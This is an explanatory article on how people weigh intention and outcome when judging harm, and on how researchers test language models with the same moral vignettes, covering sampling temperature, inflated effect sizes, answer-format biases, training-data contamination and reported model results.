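# Intention and Outcome in Moral Judgments by Language Models and About AI Agents

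## How people weigh intention and outcome when they judge harm

Moral judgments of harm draw on what a person intended and knew, and on what their action caused. Usually both support the same judgment. Psychologists learn more from cases where they conflict, so they write vignettes, short stories with one or more details varied between versions. In one widely used vignette, Grace and a friend are touring a chemical plant. Grace makes her friend a coffee and stirs in a white powder she finds on the counter. Depending on the version, the powder is sugar or poison, and Grace is right or wrong about which it is.

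| Cell | What Grace believes | What the powder is | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | sugar | sugar | her friend is fine |
| Accidental harm | sugar | poison | her friend dies |
| Attempted harm | poison | sugar | her friend is fine |
| Intentional harm | poison | poison | her friend dies |

The four-cell design crosses a harmful or innocent intention with a harmful or harmless outcome. Accidents (innocent intention, harmful outcome) and failed attempts (harmful intention, harmless outcome) are the most informative cases, because a judge who looks only at intention and a judge who looks only at outcome must disagree about them. Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, gave 157 students one accident and one failed attempt each. Only about a third sided with the outcome in at least one case, by calling the accident forbidden or the attempt permissible.

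Researchers now give language models the same stories, and also rewrite the stories with a machine in Grace's place. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers questions by producing text piece by piece. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes how it responds. An AI agent is a language model that also takes actions with software tools, such as running code or sending messages.

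The table uses Grace's belief as a stand-in for her intention. A belief is what she takes to be true, a desire is what she wants, and an intention is a commitment to act that normally rests on both. For example, Grace wants her friend dead, believes the powder will kill her friend, and so decides to use it. Foresight is the expectation that a result will follow, whether or not it is wanted, as when a nurse gives an injection knowing that it will hurt. Everyday usage doesn't clearly separate intention from foresight, since people tend to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad and unintentional when it is good, a pattern known as the side-effect effect. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) also include skill and awareness in the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Many vignettes leave out much of this information. In the attempted-harm version printed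 in *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, Grace puts in sugar that she believes is poison, and readers have to infer that she wants her friend to die.

### The four cells as a formula

Suppose people rate each story from 1 to 7. Let I be 1 if the intention is harmful and 0 if it is innocent, and let O be 1 if the outcome is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The average rating J in any cell is then

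J = b0 + bI·I + bO·O + bIO·I·O

Here b0 is the rating when nothing is wrong at all. The intention weight bI is how much the rating changes when only the intention changes, and the outcome weight bO is how much it changes when only the outcome does. The interaction bIO is whatever extra the two produce together. Some invented averages show how to read the weights off:

| Question | No harm | Accidental harm | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |
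|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the act? | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| How much punishment? | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 6.7 |

For wrongness, b0 is 1.5, bI is 5.5 − 1.5 = 4 and bO is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. These sum to 6.5, which equals the intentional-harm rating, so the interaction is zero. For punishment, b0 is 1.2, bI is 3 and bO is 2. These sum to 6.2, but the intentional-harm rating is 6.7, so the interaction is 0.5. A bad outcome therefore raises the punishment rating by 2 points for an agent who meant no harm and by 2.5 for one who did.

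The rating for attempted harm minus the rating for accidental harm equals bI − bO, whatever the interaction. The difference is 3 points for wrongness and 1 for punishment. If it were negative, the judge would be treating someone who caused harm by accident as worse than someone who tried to cause harm and failed.

### Wrongness and punishment have different inputs

The invented numbers resemble a real pattern. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, went beyond the four cells by varying belief, desire and outcome separately. In one of the eight settings, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel, and whether the hand gets burned. Visitors to a research website each read eight such stories, and 160 people answered each question. The table gives the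 share of the variation in average ratings within a setting that each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Ratings of wrongness judge the act and barely depend on whether anyone got hurt. Ratings of blame, which judge how much the agent deserves criticism for the act, depend on it a good deal, as do ratings of punishment. The percentages overstate how much the effects differ, because shares of variation grow with the square of an effect. Comparing square roots instead shows that belief changed wrongness ratings between four and five times as much as the outcome did, and blame ratings about one and a half times as much. Anyone comparing two sets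 of moral judgments therefore has to check that both groups answered the same question.

Belief also consistently affected judgments more than desire did. In Cushman's example, serving a guest a cake that you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm, whereas merely hoping that an ordinary cake is poisoned seems to wrong nobody. Participants may have inferred a desire from a stated belief, however, so the design may not have fully separated the effects of the two.

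The effects mostly just added up, and this was a surprise. An older tradition in psychology, attribution theory, held that people blame only those who caused some harm, which predicts a large interaction: with no harm done, intention should stop mattering. It went on mattering just as much. (The 0.5 in the invented punishment row is there for the arithmetic. Cushman found no significant interaction for punishment.)

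Cushman's explanation is that two processes compete. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the mental state of the person who did it. This predicts that if the intended victim is harmed by something unrelated, people should punish the would-be attacker less than if no harm had occurred, because they attribute the harm to another cause. Cushman tested this with a story in which a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly certain that the rival has a deadly allergy to them. In one version nothing happens. In the other the rival dies of an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. The share of readers who gave the runner no prison time rose from 19.5% when nothing happened to 34.5% when the rival died, and from 16% to 45% in a second sample. A single pair of stories is weak evidence for such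 an odd effect, though a related experiment across all eight settings found a result in the same direction.

Children appear to move from judging harm by outcome towards judging it by intention between the ages of about three and seven. This shift seems to happen sooner for judgments of wrongness than for judgments about punishment. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mental states* that the youngest children may see accidents as carelessness, rather than judging by outcome.

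### Negligence and the path to blame

That last possibility applies to adults too. In Cushman's example, Jenny believes the metal is safe to weld, but readers can still feel she should have known better. The outcome might then increase blame by making her seem less careful, without a separate process that reacts to harm.

Malle and colleagues base their account of blame on this kind of inference. In their path model, a judge who sees that a norm has been violated first asks whether an agent caused the violation, and then whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, the judge considers the agent's reasons, so killing in self-defence draws far less blame than killing for money. If it was unintentional, the judge asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. If Grace took the powder from a bowl marked "sugar" in the visitors'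 canteen, she could have done little to prevent the harm. If she works at the plant and took it from an unlabelled jar, she had both the duty and the knowledge to check.

People follow this order by default but skip steps when they already know the answers. The model also explains why people should hold blame to a stricter standard of evidence than judgments of wrongness. Blame targets a person and can harm them, so others expect the blamer to justify it, whereas they often accept "it's just wrong" without further argument. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that there was little direct evidence on the obligation step, since most experiments had used agents who clearly had the obligation.

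Negligence is a form of unintentional harm in which the agent fails to take the care a reasonable agent would have taken. A reckless agent knows of a substantial risk and takes it anyway, whereas a negligent agent should have known of the risk but didn't. *Judging accidental harm* (Margoni and Surian, 2021) divides negligence into a lack of due care and a harm the agent could have foreseen, and varies the two separately. In its scenario, a waitress named Helen steps on a cradle under a table and hits the baby in it. She was moving either carefully or carelessly, and she either knew or didn't know the baby was there. Carelessness raised the punishment people thought she deserved by about one standard deviation when she knew about the baby, but made no detectable difference when she didn't.

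The experiment was small, with 48 participants, and a follow-up with 30 complicates its findings. In the follow-up, the agent did something on purpose without realising that it would hurt anyone, such as taking the last free seat on a bus when an old man also wanted it. This time people judged the careful agent more harshly than the absent-minded one, perhaps because his care suggested that he had known about the harm. People also disagree about what reasonable care requires. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that American courts have disagreed on whether an accident is negligent when the precaution that would have prevented it is uncommon.

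### Is the outcome effect a mistake?

An outcome effect is a difference in how people judge two agents when only the outcomes of their actions differ. Cushman illustrates it with two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who both skid off an icy road. The one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, and the one who hits and kills a child faces at least two and a half years in prison. Philosophers discuss such pairs as cases of moral luck. They are puzzling because people seem to hold the second driver more responsible while also believing that nobody is responsible for what they couldn't control.

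In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments to find out where the difference comes from. The 2,043 participants were all recruited online in the United States. In the main story, Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She expects no flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens for them. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other an unforeseen downpour floods the houses and a worker and his two children drown.

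Each participant in the basic experiment read one ending. Those who read about the drownings thought that a flood had been more likely, that Ms. Russel had had weaker reasons to expect a dry year, and that she was more negligent. They also blamed her more and assigned her more punishment. The gap was 0.61 standard deviations for negligence, 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment. When the analysis controlled for the ratings of her reasons and negligence, the outcome had no significant effect on blame, but about two thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

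A bad outcome makes people think harm was more likely, which makes the agent seem negligent and therefore more blameworthy. The first step is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The statistical evidence for this chain is weak on its own, particularly because participants always answered the questions in the same order and may have wanted to be consistent. A further experiment manipulated the first step directly by telling participants that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The outcome then no longer had a significant effect on judgments of negligence, and its effects on blame and punishment shrank by about half.

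Kneer and Skoczeń call the effect of outcome on blame an error. Their main evidence comes from showing people both outcomes side by side. A majority then gave the lucky and the unlucky farmer the same blame, and 86% did so in a second story, about a driver speeding through a junction. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that if people drop a distinction as soon as they notice they are drawing it, it was never part of what they mean by blame. For punishment, only about half rated the two agents alike in either story. People who still punish the unlucky agent more when they can see that luck is the only difference seem to be applying a standard they accept. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that this standard reflects the practical purposes of punishment, such as deterrence. But the gap in punishment was roughly half as large when people saw both outcomes, so some of its usual size may also be error.

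The participants' disagreement could be reasonable, because a flood is evidence of risk to a judge who doesn't know how dangerous the river was. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 5% or 50%, which averages to 27.5%. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her estimate to about 46% after a flood and lower it to about 21% after a dry year. Two groups of sensible judges who saw different outcomes would disagree, just as the participants did. Such a judge would also give the same figure for two farms on the same river, and would accept an expert's estimate of 5%. So the side-by-side result and the expert result are both consistent with either this reasoning or hindsight bias.

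The participants' ratings of Ms. Russel's reasons suggest that they made an error. The story fixes what she knew, and a later flood can't change the reasons she had in the spring. Yet the outcome shifted this rating more than any other except punishment, and this rating mediated the outcome's effect on blame. For blame, then, "error" seems the better description when the story settles what the agent could have known. If the risk is left uncertain, as it usually is in real cases, some of the outcome effect is reasonable inference.

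The two research programmes still disagree about blame. Cushman groups it with punishment, as a judgment that depends on the harm caused. Kneer and Skoczeń find it closer to wrongness, and suspect that the wording explains the difference, since Cushman asked how much blame the agent deserves and they asked how blameworthy she is. Their own data don't fully settle the question. In both stories, the outcome still had a small effect on blame after the expert's testimony, even though perceived negligence no longer differed significantly between outcomes.

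### Praise, and the victim's point of view

Intention may outweigh outcome only when people assign blame. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) had about 620 Chinese participants read stories of harm and another 628 read stories of help, each in the four-cell form. They then predicted blame and praise from the participants' own ratings of how intentional the act was and how much harm or help it did. For blame, the standardised coefficients were 0.70 for intention and 0.26 for outcome. For praise, they were 0.44 and 0.51. These coefficients are similar to bI and bO in the formula but not the same, because they are based on participants' ratings rather than the experimenters' 0s and 1s. One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that people check for intent before blaming someone because wrongful blame does a lot of damage, while misplaced praise does little.

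Whether intention or outcome mattered more for blame also depended on who was judging. When participants judged as bystanders, reading about a neighbour poisoned by insecticide or colleagues made ill by bad sushi, intention mattered more than outcome (0.62 to 0.35). When they imagined being the person harmed, outcome mattered more than intention (0.52 to 0.40). The question's wording also changed, from how much the agent should be blamed to whether "you" would blame them, which may explain some of the reversal.

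## Giving a moral judgment experiment to a language model

To test a language model, a researcher sends it a prompt, the text to which the model responds. The prompt contains Grace's story and a question, such as how wrong Grace's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researcher records the model's rating for each of the four cells, then calculates intention and outcome weights as she would for people. The hard part is separating the model's judgment of Grace from its reaction to the format of the experiment.

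### From story to question

The researcher first chooses the stories. Published stories come with human data, but the model's training text may include them. New stories avoid that problem but need new human participants. The researcher then varies one detail at a time and keeps every other word the same.

It is easy to introduce mistakes when a program assembles the stories. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an experiment in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The original program had distributed the characters unevenly between the two options, so a model that tended to pick the second option would seem to prefer whichever characters appeared there more often. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, several apparent preferences disappeared, and some models seemed to be choosing at random.

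The question, the scale and the order of presentation also have to match the human study. Seeing both endings changed how Kneer and Skoczeń's participants assigned blame, so if each person read only one ending, each conversation with the model should contain only one. Starting a new conversation for every story also stops earlier answers from influencing later ones. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) found that GPT-3.5's answers to later survey questions shifted to fit the political label it had already given itself.

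### Temperature and repeated samples

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers ask many times. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a score z. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Suppose that only "5" and "6" have a real chance of being the answer, and that the score for "6" is 2 points higher. The model then answers "6" about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1, and 73% at 2. The average rating changes little, but the standard deviation rises from 0.13 to 0.32 and then 0.44. The researcher's choice of temperature therefore partly determines how much the answers vary.

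If 200 people rate Grace's accident, their ratings differ because they have different moral views and read the story differently. Taking 200 samples from one model is more like asking one person 200 times and erasing their memory in between. The samples show how consistently the model answers this prompt. Taking more of them makes the average for the prompt more precise but gives no information about other stories or wordings. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers from ten recent models but still based his margins of error on the dilemmas, with at most 18 in any comparison.

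Park and colleagues found the difference by accident. In 2023, they gave GPT-3.5 the materials of 14 psychology studies, about 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 1. They couldn't analyse six of the studies as planned because the model gave the same answer to a key question in nearly every run. One of the six tested the side-effect effect, using a story in which a company chairman makes a decision with a harmful side effect. The model assigned him the maximum blame in all 520 runs, whereas 49% of people did so in a large human study. Telling the model to answer as people of different ages, races and religions didn't necessarily make its answers more varied. In another of the studies, it called pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others impermissible in all 982 runs with such descriptions, a judgment that about 83% of people share.

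Some of this uniformity had little to do with moral judgment. When the side effect was helpful, the model gave the chairman the maximum praise in more than 99% of runs, but it gave him no praise in 96% of runs after Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options.

Low variation has persisted in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put 2,939 everyday dilemmas to GPT-4.1 three times each, and it gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of them.

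### How low variation inflates effect sizes

Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. This helps in comparing studies that use different scales, but it misleads when one group barely varies. Here are some invented wrongness ratings:

| | Intentional harm | Accidental harm | Difference | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
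| People | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Model | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 10.3 |

Harm occurs in both columns, so the difference between them is the effect of intention. Measured by d, this effect is about seven times as large for the model as for people, but on the rating scale it is about 1.3 times as large. Lowering the temperature would raise the model's d further without changing how the model ranks the two acts.

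Real data can be more misleading than this. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked 374 Americans and several models to rate how ethical various acts were, from −4 to +4. One act was setting traps to kill stray cats, and a reworded version replaced the cats with rats. The change raised people's average rating by 4.0 points, from −2.8 to 1.2. It raised the average rating from a small version of GPT-4 by only 2.4 points, from −4.0 to −1.6. But the model's ten runs hardly varied, so its d works out at about 9, against about 2 for people. A researcher who compared only d would conclude that the model was far more sensitive to the change than people were, even though its average rating moved much less.

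Comparisons should therefore start from the raw weights on the rating scale. If a standardised figure is needed, dividing both differences by the human standard deviation avoids the distortion. In the invented example, this gives 1.5 for people and 1.9 for the model.

Correlations also don't show whether a model's effects are the same size as people's. If the model's effects are all exactly ten times as large, the correlation is still perfect. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores simulated participants separately on whether they show the same effects as people and on whether those effects are the same size.

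Averages also don't show how the answers are distributed. In the invented data, if the ratings follow a rough bell curve, about one person in six condemns the accident quite strongly, rating it 5 or higher, while the model practically never does. An average of 4 could come from all 4s or from equal numbers of 1s and 7s. Liu and colleagues tested ten current models on 12 classic studies and found that the models' answers tended to form two extreme clusters where people's formed a single cluster.

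### Answers that follow the form of the question

Many studies ask for a choice instead of a rating, and the format of the options can determine the result. Oh and Demberg gave LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, the same 50,000 driving scenarios with different labels on the options. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The nine preferences they measured, including young against old and passengers against pedestrians, almost entirely reversed.

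Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Answering "no" to both is contradictory, but models are prone to do it. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people on dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to 404 Media, the gap between the two forms of the question averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

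The likely cause is the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had a strong bias towards "no", but the version without fine-tuning didn't. This bias could easily be mistaken for a moral view. A model that tends to answer "no" will seem harsh when asked whether Grace's accident was permissible and lenient when asked whether it was forbidden.

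Huang found that the obvious remedy, reversing the question and averaging the two answers, doesn't always reveal the bias. A "yes" differs from a "no" in its wording, often in its position on the page, and in whether it affirms what the question proposes. Huang varied these separately and measured the bias from each on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, had a combined bias of 0.91, made up of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions, but when neutral labels such as A and B stood for the two verdicts, it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative one, whichever way round the question was asked. Reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others.

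Graded scales and free-text answers both did better. The graded scales gave fairly consistent results across 24 versions of the rating question. For the free-text answers, Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify each one. Two different classifier models agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the free-text results correlated at about 0.87 with the graded ratings.

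### Why accidents are a hard case

Huang also found that the form of the question affects a model's answer most when the model is close to undecided, and hardly at all when it strongly favors one answer. People and models usually strongly favor one answer about deliberate poisoning, but they are more likely to be close to undecided about an accident.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest the same. They took their dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. A separate model then rewrote the posts, and the four models judged them again. Small edits, such as an added remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the post in the third person flipped 27.3%.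 Asking for an explanation before the verdict, with the post unchanged, flipped 22.8%.

Verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped in 54.0% of cases, and verdicts of "other at fault" in only 8.9%. The ordering is probably more reliable than the exact rates, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Another passage gives 30.2% for "no one at fault", and the category rates imply an overall flip rate above 18%, but the paper reports 12.4%.

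"No one at fault" is the natural verdict on an accident that involved no negligence. If it is also the least stable verdict, measurement error will differ across the four cells of the design. Anything that shifts judgments of accidents also shifts the outcome weight. A model's judgments could therefore appear to depend on outcomes under one wording but not another, even if it condemned deliberate harm equally under both.

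Applying the Reddit results to accidents is an extrapolation, because the posts are mostly about quarrels, not unforeseen harm. Some flips may also be reasonable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can change how prominent someone's intentions are, and this should affect a judgment of blame.

### Stories the model may already know

Psychologists have reused the story of Grace's coffee for years, and both the story and people's typical responses to it are easy to find online. A model trained on that text might reproduce the published result without inferring what Grace believed. This problem, called training-data contamination, can make a model look more human than it is and cause it to miss a change in the story.

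Schröder and colleagues tested for the second problem by taking 30 acts from earlier studies and changing a few words, or even one letter, to give each a different meaning. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". People's average rating of this act rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4's stayed close to −3.9. Human and GPT-4 ratings correlated at 0.99 on the original wordings but at 0.53 on the new ones. Across all 30 acts, GPT-4's ratings of the old and new versions correlated at 0.99, and people's at 0.54.

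This result is worrying for four-cell experiments, which often depend on a single word such as "sugar" or "poison". It doesn't prove that GPT-4 had memorised the items, because a model might also fail to respond to small changes in unfamiliar sentences. Some of the new versions were bizarre, such as one in which a man stopped his wife from "leaving earth", and the study tested only older models. Llama 3.1 responded more to the changes, though still less than people did.

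New stories are the most direct remedy for contamination, provided that people judge them too. Writing them by hand is slow, so some researchers use procedural generation, in which a program fills the slots of a template with different people, objects and harms. This can produce thousands of unpublished stories, although the underlying plot may still be familiar. The next section describes a set of procedurally generated dilemmas and Almeida and colleagues' replications of published experiments. The replications are more exposed to contamination.

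Two further checks are useful with any set of stories. The first is a comprehension check, which asks the model what Grace believed and what happened to her friend, preferably in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't influence the moral judgment. If the model gets these facts wrong, its rating is weak evidence of how it weighs intention. The second is to repeat each story in several wordings with the same facts. A good study checks that the model's ratings change when sugar becomes poison but not when "stirs in" becomes "adds".

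### What a study has to report

Current practice varies a good deal. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), researchers entered published dilemmas through the models' ordinary web pages at the default settings, and repeated the request when a model declined to answer. This resembles how most people use chatbots, but it leaves the temperature unknown. To believe that a model judges accidents more harshly than people do, a reader needs at least the following:

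- The full text of every prompt, the exact model version, the date and the temperature. Where a model can reason before answering, the study should report how much it actually reasoned. On its low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning in 96.5% of Huang's calls.
- The source of the stories, whether they were public before the model's training, and how often the model passed the comprehension check.
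- The number of stories, paraphrases and repeated samples, as three separate figures, with margins of error that reflect the number of stories.
- The number of refusals and invalid answers in each cell. In Oh and Demberg's first run, a fifth of the answers chose neither option. If refusals are more common in one cell than in another, leaving them out can change the weights.
- The average, standard deviation and full distribution of ratings in each cell, for the model and for people who answered the same question about the same stories.
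- How far the ratings move when the researcher paraphrases the story, reverses the question or relabels the options, and how far they move when nothing changes at all. If rewording shifts the accident rating by half a point, a half-point difference between the model and people is not yet a finding about moral judgment.

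## How language models judge accidents, failed attempts and bad luck

A search of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that gives a language model all four versions of Grace's story, or new stories built the same way, and reports its average rating of each version alongside people's. One may exist in a psychology journal whose papers aren't on arXiv. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) is an early precedent. It gave LaMDA, a Google language model, experiments from developmental psychology, including one that tests whether children consider an actor's intention when they evaluate him. LaMDA scored higher on the social and moral tasks as a group than on the tasks about other people's beliefs, but it is several generations out of date.

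The most important missing figure is the difference between a current model's ratings of accidents and of failed attempts, which would show whether intention or outcome affects its judgments more. The existing studies each change one factor, such as the outcome, whether the harm served the agent's plan, what the agent knew, or which precaution the agent skipped. They use different stories, scales and models, so combining their results wouldn't give the relative weight of every factor.

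### Same act, different luck

Researchers have measured the outcome weight most directly, but only in models released in 2023. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, replicated eight experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. Two of them came from Kneer and Skoczeń's research on hindsight, in which someone takes a risk that ends either harmlessly or badly. The person means no harm in either version, so the difference between the two ratings is the outcome weight, bO.

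In the first design, the model saw one ending per conversation. It estimated the risk before learning what happened, then answered six questions with its estimate still in the conversation. In the second design, the model read both endings and rated both agents. The table gives the outcome effects as Cohen's d. "Risk and care" covers four of the six ratings: how likely the harm was, how weak the agent's reasons were for expecting no harm, how reckless he was and how negligent he was.

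| Judge | One ending per conversation | Both endings together |
|---|---|---|
| People | at most 0.83 | at most 0.26 for risk and care, more for blame and punishment |
| GPT-4 | somewhere from 1.43 to 5.97 | not significant for risk and care, significant for blame and punishment |
| Claude 2.1 | negligence 5.77, blame 4.47, punishment 2.86 | negligence 1.73, blame 6.37, punishment 5.62 |
| Llama 2 | somewhere from 1.43 to 5.97 | 3.32 to 6.01 for every rating but one |
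| Gemini Pro | 3.00 and 2.70 for the two ratings of risk, others not significant | none significant |

Gemini Pro gave fewer than 30 usable answers out of 100 in each design, so its null results are weak evidence that it lacks the effect. Almeida and colleagues conclude that the other three models exaggerate an effect already present in people, partly because the models' answers vary less than people's do.

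Some of the exaggeration may arise because the models' ratings varied less than people's. In the first design, the models' ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.88, against 1.62 for people, which alone would nearly double d. Dividing by the human figure instead would cut the smallest of these effects from 1.43 to about 0.8, which is no larger than the biggest effect in people, but would leave Claude 2.1's effect on negligence at about 3. This conversion is rough because Claude's own answers may have varied less than the average across models. Still, the exaggeration looks genuine for Claude 2.1, and it is harder to judge for GPT-4 and Llama 2.

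Claude's average ratings in this design nonetheless correlated with people's at 0.75, and GPT-4's at 0.84.

The second design is more revealing because the models' results differed. GPT-4 put the chance of harm at 50% for both agents in all 99 of its valid runs and rated them about equally negligent, so hindsight bias can't explain why it blamed the unlucky agent more and assigned him more punishment. In assigning blame, GPT-4 was closer to Cushman's participants than to Kneer and Skoczeń's, most of whom blamed both agents equally. Seeing both endings increased the outcome's effect on how much Claude 2.1 blamed the agents, the opposite of what happens in people.

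These models had no chance to reflect, though, because they were told to return numbers without explaining their reasoning, and in the second design they returned twelve at once. A model that reasons first might notice that luck is the only difference, and then either even out the blame or decide that luck matters.

Memorisation is less of a concern here than with Grace's coffee, because Kneer and Skoczeń published their paper in 2023 and it had little time to spread through training data. Almeida and colleagues also question whether models should match people on this task. If the outcome effect is a bias, training a model to agree with people would leave it as biased as they are.

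None of the newer studies below changes only the outcome. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closest. It had the model Qwen3 rate moral vignettes for wrongness, harm and intention, and the wrongness ratings rose with the harm ratings. But both ratings came from the model, and worse acts usually do more harm, so the correlation doesn't show how much the outcome alone affects the model's judgment.

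### Harm as a means and as a side effect

The available studies vary the role that harm plays in the agent's plan, and none of them changes only whether the agent intends harm. Harm is a means if the plan needs it, and a side effect if the plan would work just as well without it. The agent can usually foresee the harm in both cases.

Almeida and colleagues tested models on the story of a company chairman who approves a profitable program and says that he doesn't care what it does to the environment. In one version the program harms the environment, and in the other it helps. In the original study, 82% of people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said that he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional and the help unintentional in every run. Llama 2 showed the same tendency less consistently. The chairman's plan and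 attitude are the same in both versions, so the experiment shows how whether a side effect is good or bad changes whether a model calls it intentional. It doesn't show how much intention then affects the model's moral judgment. The story is also twenty years old and widely quoted, and Schröder and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to keep its old answer when the meaning of a familiar item changes.

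Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 write new stories instead of using published ones. They began with a diagram of causes and effects, had the model fill in the people and events, and assembled the pieces into dilemmas. In one, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, but residents will lose the use of it for a while. Each scenario has eight versions. Noor's differ in whether the residents' loss is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor renovates the park or fails to stop a colleague from doing so.

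One hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the bad result in ten of these scenarios. Both the people and the models found harm less permissible and more intended when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. For people, avoidability had the larger effect, shifting permissibility by 0.24, compared with 0.09 for means versus side effect. Whether the agent acted or failed to intervene had no clear effect in the predicted direction on the people or either model.

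Across the 80 items, people and both models rated an act less permissible the more intentional they thought the harm was. The correlation was weaker in the models, but this doesn't necessarily mean they gave intention less weight. They often gave intention a neutral rating or the lowest one, and ratings that vary so little limit how strong a correlation can be. The two models also agreed less with each other about intention, where their ratings correlated at 0.30, than about permissibility, where they correlated at 0.63. The link between intention and permissibility also doesn't show which judgment influences the other. The chairman story suggests that disapproval can make the harm seem intended.

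The harm occurs in all eight versions, so the design cannot measure how much the outcome affects judgments. The harm is also mild, such as closing a park rather than killing a friend. Fränken and colleagues left out their severe cases because they expected serious harm to mask the other effects.

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead gathers its stories from 24 published papers. It has 144 stories about causes and 62 about moral dilemmas, and 25 people answered yes or no to each. Experts marked which factors each story contained. Factors in the moral stories include whether the harm is a means or a side effect and whether it was avoidable. An agent's awareness is a factor only in the causal stories. In a typical causal story, Suzy is already on a merry-go-round horse that holds one child when Billy climbs on, although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks. The question is whether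 Billy caused it to break, not whether he deserves blame, so the awareness factor doesn't measure how much foresight affects judgments of blame.

The models' agreement with people was low. Each answer counted as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and GPT-4, the best model, matched the human answer on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. People were split on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. GPT-4 did better where people had a clear view. When a moral story that people answered "yes" was paired with one they answered "no", GPT-4 gave the first a higher chance of "yes" about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More training on human feedback didn't reliably help. Between two versions of GPT-3.5, agreement rose from 38% to 41% on causal stories but fell from 32% to 20% on moral ones.

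Besides measuring agreement, Nie and colleagues estimated how much each factor changes the chance of a "yes", averaged over the other factors. This is the same idea as the weights in the four-cell formula. They found that the factors affect models' answers quite differently from people's, even as overall agreement improves from one generation of models to the next.

Almeida and colleagues gave four models a story in which Billy and Suzy arrive at an office at the same time and set off a motion detector. In some versions, Billy is there against orders. When the detector needs two people to trigger it, people call Billy more of a cause if he broke a rule, and all four models did the same. When one person is enough, people call him less of a cause if he broke the rule, presumably because the alarm would have gone off without him. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still called him more of a cause. A model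 that judges this way would hold rule-breakers responsible for accidents that would have happened anyway.

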